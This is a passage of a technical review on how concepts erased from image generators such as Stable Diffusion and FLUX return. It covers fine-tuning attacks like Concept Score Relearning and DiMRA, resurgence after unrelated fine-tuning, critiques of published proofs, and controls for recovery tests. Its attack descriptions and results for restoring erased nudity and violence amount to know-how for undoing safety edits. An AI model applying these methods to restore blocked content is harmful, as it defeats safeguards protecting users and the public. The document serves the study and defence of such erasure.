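Reversed ESD and ReFLUX both use the difference between a model's predictions with and without the concept's name. Concept Score Relearning, which Tae and colleagues published in September 2026, relies only on this difference. It changes all the weights in Stable Diffusion's U-Net and about a fifth of those in FLUX's transformer.

Both predictions come from the original model and the same noisy latent. Writing $f$ for whatever the model predicts, the difference between the conditional prediction (with the prompt $c$) and the unconditional one (with an empty prompt) is

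$$d_c = f_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - f_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Training then moves the erased model's own prediction for $c$ towards a target built from these two predictions:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \left(f_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\, d_c\right)\rVert^2\right]$$

In the Van Gogh example, the difference is 0.3. At $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.5, so the erased model learns to copy the original. At $\eta = 2$ the target is 0.8, which is higher than the original predicts. The target has the same form as classifier-free guidance, so training with $\eta$ above 1 builds some of the effect of guidance into the weights.

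This works on both kinds of model because it needs only two predictions from the same starting point. The function $f$ gives the predicted noise in Stable Diffusion and the predicted velocity in FLUX. The formula doesn't use cross-attention or the columns of an attention matrix, which tie other attacks to one design. A velocity $v$ corresponds to the noise $z_s + (1-s)v$, so subtracting one noise prediction from the other cancels the latent $z_s$ and leaves $(1-s)$ times the velocity difference. Tae and colleagues don't rely on this conversion, because each model learns from differences in its own kind of prediction.

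The attack makes the noisy latents by adding noise to the original model's own pictures of the concept. These latents resemble those the model would pass through while drawing the concept, so training corrects the predictions it uses to draw it, rather than teaching it to reproduce the pictures. When Tae and colleagues used landscapes instead, on models from which ESD had erased nudity, the success rate fell from 32.98% to 10.53% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 38.25% to 2.81% on FLUX.1 [dev]. The target still used the concept's name, so the difference alone was not enough.

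The main test covered six erasure methods on both models, including ESD, Ablating Concepts and MACE, which were mentioned earlier. Of the other three, EraseAnything was made for FLUX and trains an adapter. EAP looks for the concepts that erasure damages most and protects them during training, and ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the concept. Few of the six methods supported both models, so Tae and colleagues adapted the rest.

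The next table gives the success rates for nudity, counting only explicit content. By this measure, the original FLUX.1 [dev] scored 19.65% and the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 52.28%. CSR stands for Concept Score Relearning.

| Erasure method | FLUX: erased | FLUX: ReFLUX | FLUX: CSR | SD 1.4: erased | SD 1.4: ReFLUX | SD 1.4: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.51% | 3.51% | 33.33% | 0.70% | 8.77% | 35.79% |
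| EraseAnything | 10.18% | 17.19% | 52.63% | 12.98% | 24.56% | 59.30% |
| Ablating Concepts | 18.60% | 21.75% | 53.33% | 10.53% | 13.68% | 38.25% |
| EAP | 1.75% | 22.81% | 53.68% | 1.75% | 3.16% | 33.33% |
| ConceptPrune | 9.47% | 1.05% | 51.58% | 23.86% | 25.26% | 55.09% |
| MACE | 2.11% | 2.11% | 58.25% | 1.75% | 2.11% | 20.00% |
| Mean | 7.60% | 11.40% | 50.47% | 8.60% | 12.92% | 40.29% |

Concept Score Relearning undid most of the erasure on Stable Diffusion, with a mean recovered fraction of 0.73. On FLUX the mean is about 3.6, so the attack did more than restore the concept. The attacked models produced explicit images more than twice as often as the original FLUX.1 [dev] did on the same prompts.

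This excess comes from setting $\eta$ above 1, not from copying the original model. When Tae and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 on the ESD-erased models, the success rate was 10.88% on FLUX and 17.89% on Stable Diffusion, for recovered fractions of about 0.46 and 0.33. Larger values gave much higher success rates, which on FLUX exceeded the original model's. These comparisons come from single runs on one erasure method, but the gap is large. The headline figures therefore combine recovery of the erased concept with deliberate exaggeration of it.

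For violence, the mean success rate rose from 21.33% to 71.44% on FLUX and from 39.04% to 59.92% on Stable Diffusion, where erasure had evidently been less effective to begin with.

Results for artistic styles are more mixed. A generated image counted as a success if a 129-class classifier ranked the correct artist in its top three, and the figures are averages over three erasure methods.

| Style and model | Erased | After Concept Score Relearning |
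|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, FLUX.1 [dev] | 5.3% | 22.0% |
| Van Gogh, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Picasso, FLUX.1 [dev] | 11.3% | 73.3% |
| Picasso, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.0% | 85.3% |

Van Gogh's low score on FLUX may be due more to FLUX or the classifier than to erasure. The classifier never ranked either artist first for images from the original FLUX.1 [dev], so 22% could be close to the highest score that model can reach.

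Tae and colleagues also tested everyday objects, abstract ideas such as shadows, and relationships such as one person hugging another, after erasing them with ESD or EraseAnything. They kept only concepts that the original model could draw recognisably. Restoration raised scores from 8% or less to 51–69% for objects, but only to 38–52% for relationships.

The attack did little damage to the rest of the model. On ordinary captions, FID changed by less than two points in all twelve comparisons with the erased models, and sometimes improved. Pictures also matched their captions slightly better than before the attack in eleven of the twelve. This consistency makes the attack a greater threat, because an attacker can recover the concept without ending up with a worse model.

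ReFLUX did poorly in these tests even on FLUX, where it raised the mean nudity score by less than four points. But Tae and colleagues ran ReFLUX themselves and say that it trains on real pictures of the concept, whereas Jiang and colleagues originally described generating its reference pictures. Human ratings of the two attacks also differed less than the classifier scores did. Twenty volunteers, who didn't know which attack had produced which picture, rated how well each had brought back violence, styles and other concepts, giving Concept Score Relearning an average of 4.62 out of 5 and ReFLUX 4.52. The gap was larger for how well the pictures followed their prompts, at 4.74 against 3.89.

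### Which erasure methods held best

No erasure method performed best under every attack. The scores below are the success rate or classifier accuracy after each attack, so lower is better for the developer.

| Attack | Test | Held best | Gave way most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept inversion | Ten objects, SD 1.4 | Selective Amnesia, 40.3% | Safe Latent Diffusion, 79.5% |
| DreamBooth | Ten objects, SD 1.4 | ESD, 46.98% | UCE, 58.25% |
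| Reversed ESD | Ten objects, SD 1.4 | UCE, 48.80% | ESD, 76.68% |
| ReFLUX | Strict nudity, FLUX | ConceptPrune, 1.05% | EAP, 22.81% |
| Concept Score Relearning | Strict nudity, SD 1.4 | MACE, 20.00% | EraseAnything, 59.30% |
| Concept Score Relearning | Strict nudity, FLUX | ESD, 33.33% | MACE, 58.25% |
| Concept Score Relearning | Two styles, SD 1.4 | ConceptPrune, 55% | EraseAnything, 86% |
| Concept Score Relearning | Two styles, FLUX | ESD, 28% | EraseAnything, 63% |

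MACE probably went from best on Stable Diffusion to worst on FLUX because Tae and colleagues ran the whole method only on Stable Diffusion. On FLUX they used just the first stage, the closed-form edit, because the second needs a segmentation program that they did not carry over. The complete method had a recovered fraction of 0.36 on Stable Diffusion, the strongest result for any erasure method in their nudity tests. But when they counted exposed skin more broadly in that setting, a prompt attack slightly outperformed Concept Score Relearning, at 34.39% against 32.63%, so MACE's advantage depends partly on which attack and measure are used.

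EraseAnything has the opposite problem on Stable Diffusion, where Tae and colleagues simplified its training to adapt it to that model. But it also did worst on styles in FLUX, the model it was designed for, so the adaptation can't be the whole reason.

Of the fine-tuning attacks, DreamBooth is the most relevant to a developer who keeps the original model private, because it needs only pictures of the concept. It recovered 0.63 of the loss under ESD and 0.74 under UCE. The experiment used a 2022 model and common objects, and it did not try to maximize the attack's effect, so these figures suggest what modest effort can achieve rather than the most an attacker could do.

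## Why erased concepts return after unrelated fine-tuning

The attacks described so far need pictures of the erased concept, the original model, or both. Concept resurgence, the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it, needs neither. Pictures without cars can't teach a model what a car looks like, so if a model with cars erased can draw them again after fine-tuning on such pictures, it must still have held most of what it needed to draw them.

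### Seven erasure methods and four kinds of concept

The term comes from *Unstable Unlearning*, which Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues posted in October 2024 and later revised. The revision tests seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, Scissorhands, SDD and EraseDiff. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff trains it to predict a preset kind of noise for the concept.

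In separate tests, Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, objects (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and unsafe content such as violence and harassment. They then fine-tuned each erased model on pictures from the same category that left out the erased concepts. For example, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities after erasing the celebrities, and pictures of things such as trout, bees and roses after erasing the objects. They mostly trained LoRA adapters, but for models erased with UCE they trained all the weights, because adapters did not restore the erased concepts.

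The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased concept, before and after this fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 | 0.000 → 0.100 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | No result | 0.000 → 0.100 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 | 0.000 → 0.367 |
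| Scissorhands | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 | 0.000 → 0.133 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 | 0.000 → 0.100 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 | 0.100 → 0.267 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

The celebrity detector recognises over 99% of the original model's celebrity portraits, so the recovered fraction is about 0.95 for ESD, 0.70 for EraseDiff, 0.37 for MACE and below 0.01 for UCE.

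Some of the other entries are weak evidence about resurgence. SalUn had hardly erased the objects to begin with, and its results varied enormously between runs. UCE's small rise on unsafe content doesn't show that its erasure is stable. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose prompts labelled at least 70% likely to produce an inappropriate picture, so at 0.649 UCE had probably removed little that could return. SDD has no unsafe-content result because it left the model unable to generate images. The Iron Man scores are based on few pictures and have wide error ranges, especially for MACE.

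The paper describes a modest return of erased concepts under MACE on all four tasks, but only the celebrity result is clear. MACE's object score fell slightly, and its rise on unsafe content was no larger than the variation between runs. UCE's increases on celebrities and objects are also too small to distinguish from chance.

The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1. With ESD, the celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929 and the unsafe-content score from 0.155 to 0.780, while the Iron Man score stayed at zero. With UCE, the celebrity score rose from 0.002 to 0.004.

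Erased concepts can return after only a little fine-tuning. In a test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, fine-tuning on a fifth of the usual pictures still brought the detector's score to 16%. Using all the pictures but only a fiftieth of the training steps brought it to 12%. Erasing more concepts at once made the return more severe under ESD, but not noticeably so under the other six methods.

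The "unrelated" fine-tuning pictures in these experiments still show other members of the erased concept's category, and the captions for celebrities and characters follow sentence patterns that also appear in the test, such as "a portrait of" followed by a name. Training on named portraits may repair a general link between names and recognisable faces, which erasing 100 celebrities could have weakened. This would explain why the number of erased celebrities matters for ESD. The experiments don't show whether training on something like pictures of furniture would have the same effect on celebrities.

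### Erased objects in response to other prompts

After fine-tuning, an erased object sometimes appeared when the prompt named something else. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model from which MACE had erased cars, and it then generated a car for the prompt "a photo of an airplane".

After fine-tuning, erased objects rarely appeared in pictures of other objects. The test used 2,000 prompts for objects that the model was supposed to keep, and counted only cases where the erased object had not appeared before fine-tuning. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 pictures, for SDD with five objects erased, though the error range was larger than the rate. With three and five objects erased, the rates were 0.30% and 0.40% for MACE, 0.37% and 0.03% for UCE, and 0.02% and zero for ESD. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff had no cases, even though their erased objects returned readily when the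 prompt named them.

A few classifier mistakes could produce rates this low, so the individual pictures show that the effect exists more reliably than the averages show how common it is. A company that generates many pictures might still encounter it.

### Ten concepts in sequence

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) chose the subjects of their fine-tuning pictures more carefully. They fine-tuned each erased model on ten concepts, one after another, using 50 pictures per concept. For an erased golf ball, the concepts ranged from golf clubs and tees through tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. For Van Gogh's style, they included Fauvism, Cubism and Surrealism.

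If the erased concept is a golf ball, a fine-tuning picture of a golf tee can easily include one. George and colleagues tried to prevent this, according to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They wrote prompts that never named the erased concept, told the image generator to avoid it where it was likely to appear, and used a classifier to discard pictures that still showed it. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 so that the erased model was not learning from images made by its original version.

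The next table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept after erasure and after all ten rounds of fine-tuning. Receler, a method not in the earlier tests, adds small adapters and trains them against hostile prompts.

| Erased concept | Original model | ESD | SalUn | MACE | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0 → 54% | 0 → 46% | 0 → 15% | 1 → 11% | 0 → 4% |
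| Dog | 100% | 18 → 100% | Not tested | 28 → 49% | 0 → 5% | 0 → 22% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0 → 39% | Not tested | 3 → 24% | 0 → 2% | Not tested |
| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 8 → 44% | 15 → 70% | Not tested | 31 → 53% | 0 → 13% |

UCE again kept object scores low. It did worse on styles, which it had not fully erased before fine-tuning. The score for Picasso's style, for instance, rose from 51% to 70%. One of the three celebrities tested also partly returned, with a score that rose from 4% to 24%, compared with 68% in the original model.

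George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier recognises it in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match their prompts, comes within 0.02 of the original model's. Requiring both can hide a large change. On nudity, Receler's classifier score rose from 0 to 61%, but Receler still counts as robust because its CLIP score stayed below the threshold.

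They also recorded how many of the ten concepts it took to revive the erased one. The supplement describes the order of the ten both as increasing similarity to the erased concept and as increasing distance from it, so it is hard to tell whether an early revival came from closely related pictures or from distant ones.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeated the ten-stage test, this time clearly starting with the concepts closest to the erased one. They confirmed that concepts return under ESD-u, the variant that trains the layers outside cross-attention, and stay erased under Receler. But golf balls returned after one stage instead of the earlier four, and Van Gogh's style after six instead of five. UCE had reduced golf balls to 1% in the earlier test, but here the classifier recognised them in 80% of pictures before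 any fine-tuning. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings or the way the text was encoded caused the difference. The speed of the return therefore depends heavily on how each group sets up the erasure.

They explain the difference between golf balls and Van Gogh by saying that a model stores an object in relatively few weights, so it comes back quickly, but spreads a style across many. George and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. In their tests, the golf ball erased with SalUn returned only after fine-tuning on three concepts, while the Van Gogh style returned after one.

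### DiMRA reverses erasure without naming its target

The experiments above imitate ordinary users, but Yuan and colleagues turned the same effect into an attack called DiMRA (Diffusion Model Relearning Attack). The attacker doesn't know what the developer erased. The attack trains the erased model on captioned auxiliary pictures of many things other than the erased concept, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss, which doesn't involve that concept either.

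In the larger of their two experiments, Yuan and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 20 kinds of object in each of 50 styles. They trained it for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 steps to erase Van Gogh's style, then attacked the erased model by training it on pictures in the other styles. Before the attack, Van Gogh was among a classifier's top three predictions for at most 2% of pictures. The table gives the highest percentage reached at any point during the attack.

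| Erasure method | 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 erasure steps | 5,000 erasure steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| Scissorhands | 60% | 35% | 12% |

About 400 attack steps were enough to reverse the first three methods. UCE is missing because Yuan and colleagues group it with methods that filter the prompt, which DiMRA isn't designed to attack.

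Yuan and colleagues tested a small model that draws ten classes of object. After 1,000 steps of erasure with Sfront, a gradient-ascent method, training on the developer's other images brought back each of the five tested classes in at least 99.6% of pictures. Classes erased with SalUn returned less often. Doubling SalUn's erasure training cut the rate for airplanes from 65% to 19%, but for cats only from 92% to 81%.

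In the Van Gogh test, the original model generated the auxiliary pictures. Training on them teaches the erased model to imitate the original on every other style, which may bring it closer to the original than training on pictures from elsewhere would. This can't be the whole explanation, since George and colleagues saw concepts return after training on pictures from a different model, and Yuan and colleagues saw classes return after training on ordinary photographs.

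### Drifting back towards the original model

Yuan and colleagues propose that erasure leaves the weights in an unstable position. The retention term keeps them close to their original values, while the forgetting term pushes them away but never reaches a minimum. Later fine-tuning with the ordinary loss drops the forgetting term, so the weights drift back toward those values.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ with an original value of 0, and erasure minimises the sum of a retention term, $\theta^2$, and a forgetting term, $(\theta-4)^2$. The sum is smallest at $\theta=2$, so erasure stops there. A user who then trains only on retained images minimises $\theta^2$ and moves the weight back to 0. If the retained images didn't depend on this weight, the forgetting term alone would determine it, so erasure would move it to 4 and later training would leave it there.

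The same thing happens with many weights. Suppose erasure has reached a minimum of $L_{\text{forget}} + b\,L_{\text{retain}}$. The two gradients must cancel there, so $\nabla L_{\text{forget}} = -b\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}$. If the user now takes a small step of size $h$ that lowers only the retention loss, the forgetting loss changes by approximately

$$-h\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}} = h\,b\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\rVert^2$$

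This is positive unless the retention gradient is zero. So training can settle and still leave the erasure unstable. To withstand this first step, the erased model also has to be at a minimum of the retention loss alone, where further training on the retained images has nothing to correct. (Aladawi and colleagues explain revival with the same product of gradients but give its sign the wrong way round. A fine-tuning step raises the forgetting loss when the product is negative.)

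The Van Gogh results partly support this account. SalUn and Scissorhands became much harder to reverse with longer erasure training, as we'd expect if the weights were approaching a more stable position. But longer training may also simply have moved the weights further from their original values.

Image quality is another rough indication of how readily an erased concept will return. At all three training lengths, Ablating Concepts, ESD and EraseDiff had the worst FID on the styles they were supposed to retain, and DiMRA reversed all three almost completely. Ordinary training has a lot to correct in a model that draws the retained styles badly. But after birds were erased from the small model, they returned in 99.9% of Sfront's pictures and only 53.7% of SalUn's, even though the two methods had similar FID scores (18.9 and 20.0).

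Yuan and colleagues test more directly whether erasure settles. Some methods replace Van Gogh's style with Abstractionism, and the test measures the share of pictures that still show Abstractionism during the attack. With 5,000 erasure steps, the lowest share was 40% for SalUn, 35% for Scissorhands and zero for EraseDiff. Van Gogh's style returned less when the share was higher, including for DiMUM, their own more resistant erasure method. But the two measurements nearly duplicate each other, because a picture that has returned to Van Gogh's style will usually no longer look like Abstractionism. A measurement made before the attack, such as the size of the retention gradient, would be better evidence.

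ESD doesn't fit the explanation well either. Its forgetting loss has a minimum, because it is a squared distance to a fixed target from the original model, and ESD has no retention term to keep its weights near the original's. They stay close anyway, so this closeness may matter more than how the developer's loss maintains it.

A model can recover an erased concept without recovering its old weights, so "drifting back" may also be misleading if it implies that the weights retrace their path. In most of Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning froze the erased model's weights and added a low-rank adapter, which can cancel part of an edit but generally can't undo a change to every direction of a matrix. Celebrities erased with ESD still returned almost completely. Yuan and colleagues report what the attacked models generate, but not whether their weights moved closer to the original's.

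*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) examines what classifiers still represent internally after erasure. It attributes much of their apparent forgetting to a mismatch between the network's last internal features and the layer that turns them into an answer. If erasure in image models also mainly breaks a connection like this, later training could repair it without learning the concept again. This is only an analogy, because the paper doesn't test image generators.

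### A proof that doesn't explain the return

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that an erased concept returns whenever the training directions from the new data overlap with it, even slightly. They prove two bounds for a simplified model, but the bounds don't support this conclusion.

The simplified model predicts noise with a single matrix $W$. Writing $x_0$ for a clean image and $x_t$ for its noisy version, its loss at step $t$ is

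$$L_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W x_t - e\rVert^2\right], \qquad x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;e$$

The erased concept is a set of directions $C$, and the matrix $P_C$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions. The proof defines successful erasure as $P_C W = 0$, so the model predicts no noise in $C$.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_t = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Wx_t - e)\,x_t^{\top}\right] = 2W\Sigma_t - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[e\,x_t^{\top}\right]$$

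where $\Sigma_t = \mathbb{E}[x_t x_t^{\top}]$. The noise is independent of the image and has an average of zero, so the image drops out of the last term and $\mathbb{E}[e\,x_t^{\top}] = \sqrt{1-a_t}\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Keeping only the part of the gradient inside $C$ gives

$$P_C\nabla L_t = 2P_C W\Sigma_t - 2\sqrt{1-a_t}\;P_C = -2\sqrt{1-a_t}\;P_C$$

The fine-tuning data appears only in $\Sigma_t$, and $P_C W = 0$ removes that term. The gradient inside the erased directions is therefore the same for every dataset, whether or not it overlaps with the concept. It is nonzero because every noisy input contains noise in every direction, and this model no longer predicts the noise in the erased ones.

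The published lower bound on the size of this gradient is $2\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$. The overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $P_S P_C P_S$, where $P_S$ projects onto $S$, which contains the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. The inequality is true, but $\gamma$ does not help produce the gradient.

The overlap term is also usually zero. If any direction $s$ in $S$ is orthogonal to $C$, then $P_C s = 0$ and

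$$s^{\top}P_S P_C P_S\,s = \lVert P_C s\rVert^2 = 0$$

If the fine-tuning data's subspace $S$ has more dimensions than the concept's subspace $C$, it must contain a direction orthogonal to $C$. That direction gives the matrix an eigenvalue of zero, which is its smallest because none are negative, so $\gamma$ is zero. For example, suppose the erased concept is the first axis of three-dimensional space, and the fine-tuning data spans the first and second axes. The data covers the concept completely, but the second axis still makes $\gamma$ zero. With a varied dataset and a narrow concept, the bound therefore guarantees only that the gradient is at least zero. The second bound, on how far the weights move, contains the same factor.

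The definition of erasure is a deeper problem. Consider one direction that is uncorrelated with the rest of the data, in which the fine-tuning images have variance $v$ and an average of zero. If $w$ is the model's coefficient for that direction, its best value is

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{1-a_t}}{a_t v + 1 - a_t}$$

At $a_t = 0.75$, the best value of $w$ is 0.5 when $v=1$. If the images never vary in this direction, $v=0$ and the best value is 2. The model then treats everything in this direction as noise and removes it, as successful erasure should. At $w=0$, the case labeled erasure in the proof, the model leaves all the noise in the picture.

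Fine-tuning from $w=0$ on images without the concept eventually takes $w$ to 2. Because $w$ passes 0.5 on the way, something like the concept might appear briefly before the model removes it. If erasure had already set $w$ to 2, the gradient for these images would be zero and the concept would not return. For images that vary in the erased direction, the gradient at $w=2$ is $2a_t v/\sqrt{1-a_t}$, which grows with the variation.

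With a better definition of erasure, overlap could bring something back in the linear model. This result differs from the published one and still concerns only a single matrix. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they don't know whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models. Their experiments show that concepts return, but the cause is still unknown.

### Why UCE holds here and fails against an attacker

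UCE was among the most stable methods in these tests, but the erased concept returns when an attacker trains on pictures of it. The results probably differ because the two kinds of training require different changes to the edited matrices.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps the erased name directly to a broader concept in the cross-attention layers. Editing those layers can't be enough to make erasure stable, since they mainly edited the same layers with ESD, and the celebrities it erased came back. When they fully trained only the cross-attention layers of a UCE model with 100 celebrities erased, the detector's score stayed at 0.001, so UCE didn't hold merely because fine-tuning missed the edited matrices.

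A short calculation suggests a better reason. One of the matrices that UCE edits turns a word vector $x$ into the output $Wx$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the matrix is then the sum of $g\,x^{\top}$ over the training words, so a step of size $h$ changes the response to an erased word $c$ by

$$\Delta W\,c = -h\sum g\,(x^{\top}c)$$

The factor $x^{\top}c$ measures how similar a training word is to the erased one. Word vectors share much, so this factor is often well above zero even for unrelated words, and the size of $g$ therefore matters more. UCE leaves the responses to other words almost unchanged, and the original model had already learned to draw what they describe. Training on them therefore produces few consistent errors to correct and does little to restore the response to $c$. This resembles the one-weight model in which the retained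 images didn't depend on the erased weight.

Fine-tuning on an attacker's pictures of the concept, captioned with its name, changes both factors. The training word is now $c$ itself, and $g$ is large because the edited model predicts generic art while the picture shows Van Gogh's brushstrokes. Each step moves the response directly towards the erased style. The calculation covers only one kind of matrix, but the other layers receive the same errors and can help correct them.

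In two experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Van Gogh's style returned less after fine-tuning on other styles than after training on Van Gogh pictures. When Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned a UCE model on ten other styles, the classifier's score for Van Gogh rose from 11% to at most 24%. Li and colleagues trained a new adapter on Van Gogh pictures from the original model. After 100 training steps, the erasure rate for UCE, ESD and two other methods was between 1.5% and 18.5%, so a detector found the style in more than four fifths of the pictures. The adapter restored the style even though UCE's edited weights were frozen, because it could supply the missing response itself. The two experiments used different classifiers and amounts of training, so the comparison isn't exact.

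UCE is a reasonable choice for erasing names and objects if the developer is mainly worried about them returning by accident, provided that the erasure worked initially and the developer checks the model again after fine-tuning. It protects much less against someone who has pictures of the concept and wants to restore it.

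## What a recovery test does and does not show

If an erased model draws golf balls again after fine-tuning on pictures of them, the erasure may never have removed the concept, or the model may have relearned it from the new pictures. The results can look the same in both cases.

New learning is fast enough that it could plausibly explain the recovery of an erased concept. DreamBooth can teach a model an unfamiliar dog in about the time that Liu and Zhang needed to restore an erased object with it. Their experiment shows that an attacker can restore erased objects quickly, but not that the erased models still contained them. A better erasure method might remove a concept that the model kept, but if the model learned the concept again, even perfect erasure would have failed, and the developer needs some way to make learning harder.

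### A model that never had the concept

The most direct control is a second model, trained the same way but without the concept. If an attack works equally well on both models, its success is not evidence that the erased model retained any of the concept.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (*Source-Free Class Relearning*, 2026) ran this comparison on image classifiers, which are networks that name what a picture shows. They removed one class at a time with ten unlearning methods, and retrained a network from scratch without that class. They then used an existing attack to rebuild the part of the final layer that recognises the missing class, using five real pictures of it. The table gives the average share of test pictures of the missing class that each network recognised before and after the attack. The Finetune method continues training on the other classes only, and Bad Teacher trains the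 network to copy an incompetent one on the class being removed.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0 → 10.5% | 0 → 39.6% | 0 → 4.2% |
| SalUn | 8.4 → 44.4% | 0 → 41.1% | 0 → 57.8% |
| Finetune | 0 → 4.8% | 0.1 → 26.3% | 0 → 47.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 → 70.9% | 0 → 88.3% | 3.4 → 86.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the attack raised SalUn's score from 0 to 41.1%, but a network retrained without the class reached 39.6%, so the rise does not prove that SalUn retained knowledge of the class. The features the retrained network had learned for the other 99 classes evidently described the missing one fairly well. On TinyImageNet, the attack barely works on the retrained network, so SalUn's 57.8% suggests that some knowledge remained.

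Dehghani and colleagues turn the comparison into a score. Let $R_f$ be the rise in accuracy on the missing class, and $R_r$ be one minus any loss of accuracy on the others. Then

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}, \qquad \Delta\text{RS} = \text{RS}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{RS}_{\text{retrained}}$$

A positive $\Delta\text{RS}$ means that the unlearned network recovers the class more readily than a network retrained without it. The main results give the largest $\Delta\text{RS}$ among the classes tested, which exaggerates the effect, because with ten classes, recovery on at least one will often exceed the retrained network's by chance. Finetune gets +0.08 on CIFAR-100 under the five-picture attack, even though its average recovery was lower than the retrained network's.

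Their own attack uses no real pictures. It generates random feature vectors, finds those the classifier is least sure about and labels them as the missing class. Even this raised the retrained CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on the missing class to 46.7%, although accuracy on the other classes fell by almost eight points. Real pictures of the missing class also tend to leave the classifier unsure, so it can do fairly well by assigning any picture it is unsure about to that class. This doesn't help an image generator, which has to produce the details of the object. These figures therefore probably overstate how much a generator could recover without having learned the concept.

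There is less evidence of this kind for image generators. Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits is the closest match, since textual inversion worked much worse on a digit the model had never seen. *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* (2023) retrained small image generators of an older type without the removed data. It compared them with the unlearned ones on picture quality, a classification task and computing time, and assumed that retraining gives perfect unlearning. Fan and colleagues retrained a ten-class diffusion model without airplanes. Fine-tuning both such a model and an erased one on airplanes would test the ambiguity directly, with far less computing than retraining Stable Diffusion.

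### Controls that need no retraining

A less demanding control is to teach the erased model something that no model has been trained on, such as an invented object. If golf balls return after 20 training steps and an invented ball with an equally distinctive surface takes 200, the model probably kept some information about golf balls. A fair match is hard to find. Pham and colleagues' comparison with rare concepts has this weakness, because rare things may also be harder to draw.

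*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) matches its controls more carefully, though it studies learned associations rather than pictures. It compares associations that a network learned and then lost with associations that had the same exposure but were never learned. In all three runs, the network relearned the lost associations faster than it learned the others. Another group, trained on a wrong but plausible answer, showed no consistent advantage over the controls, so practice with the same kind of question doesn't explain the result.

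The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a measure of relearning speed called the Anamnesis Index:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{\text{training time for the unlearned model to recover}}{\text{training time for a model retrained without the data}}$$

Both times are measured up to the point where accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the original model's. A value well below 1 suggests that the unlearned model kept some of the targeted knowledge, but a value of 1 or more does not prove that the knowledge was removed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, suppressed some of its rules by fine-tuning and then trained it on the full grammar again. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression. Longer suppression also slowed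 relearning at every level.

ESD could have a similar effect on an image model, because fine-tuning would first have to undo the training that pushed the model away from the concept. Fast recovery is therefore stronger evidence that the model retained the concept than slow recovery is that the concept was removed.

If an erased concept returns after fine-tuning on pictures that don't contain it, the model can't have learned it from those pictures. *Unstable Unlearning*, George and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all used this control, which provides the best evidence so far that image models keep concepts they seem to have lost. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied toy networks that learn logical clauses, and found that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the edit that had erased a clause.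 This suggests that the training reversed the edit rather than recovering the missing clause through random changes.

It is not obvious which data count as unrelated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that, in language models, text with a similar sentence structure revived forgotten material more than text on the same topic did. A test on image models should therefore vary the captions as well as the pictures.

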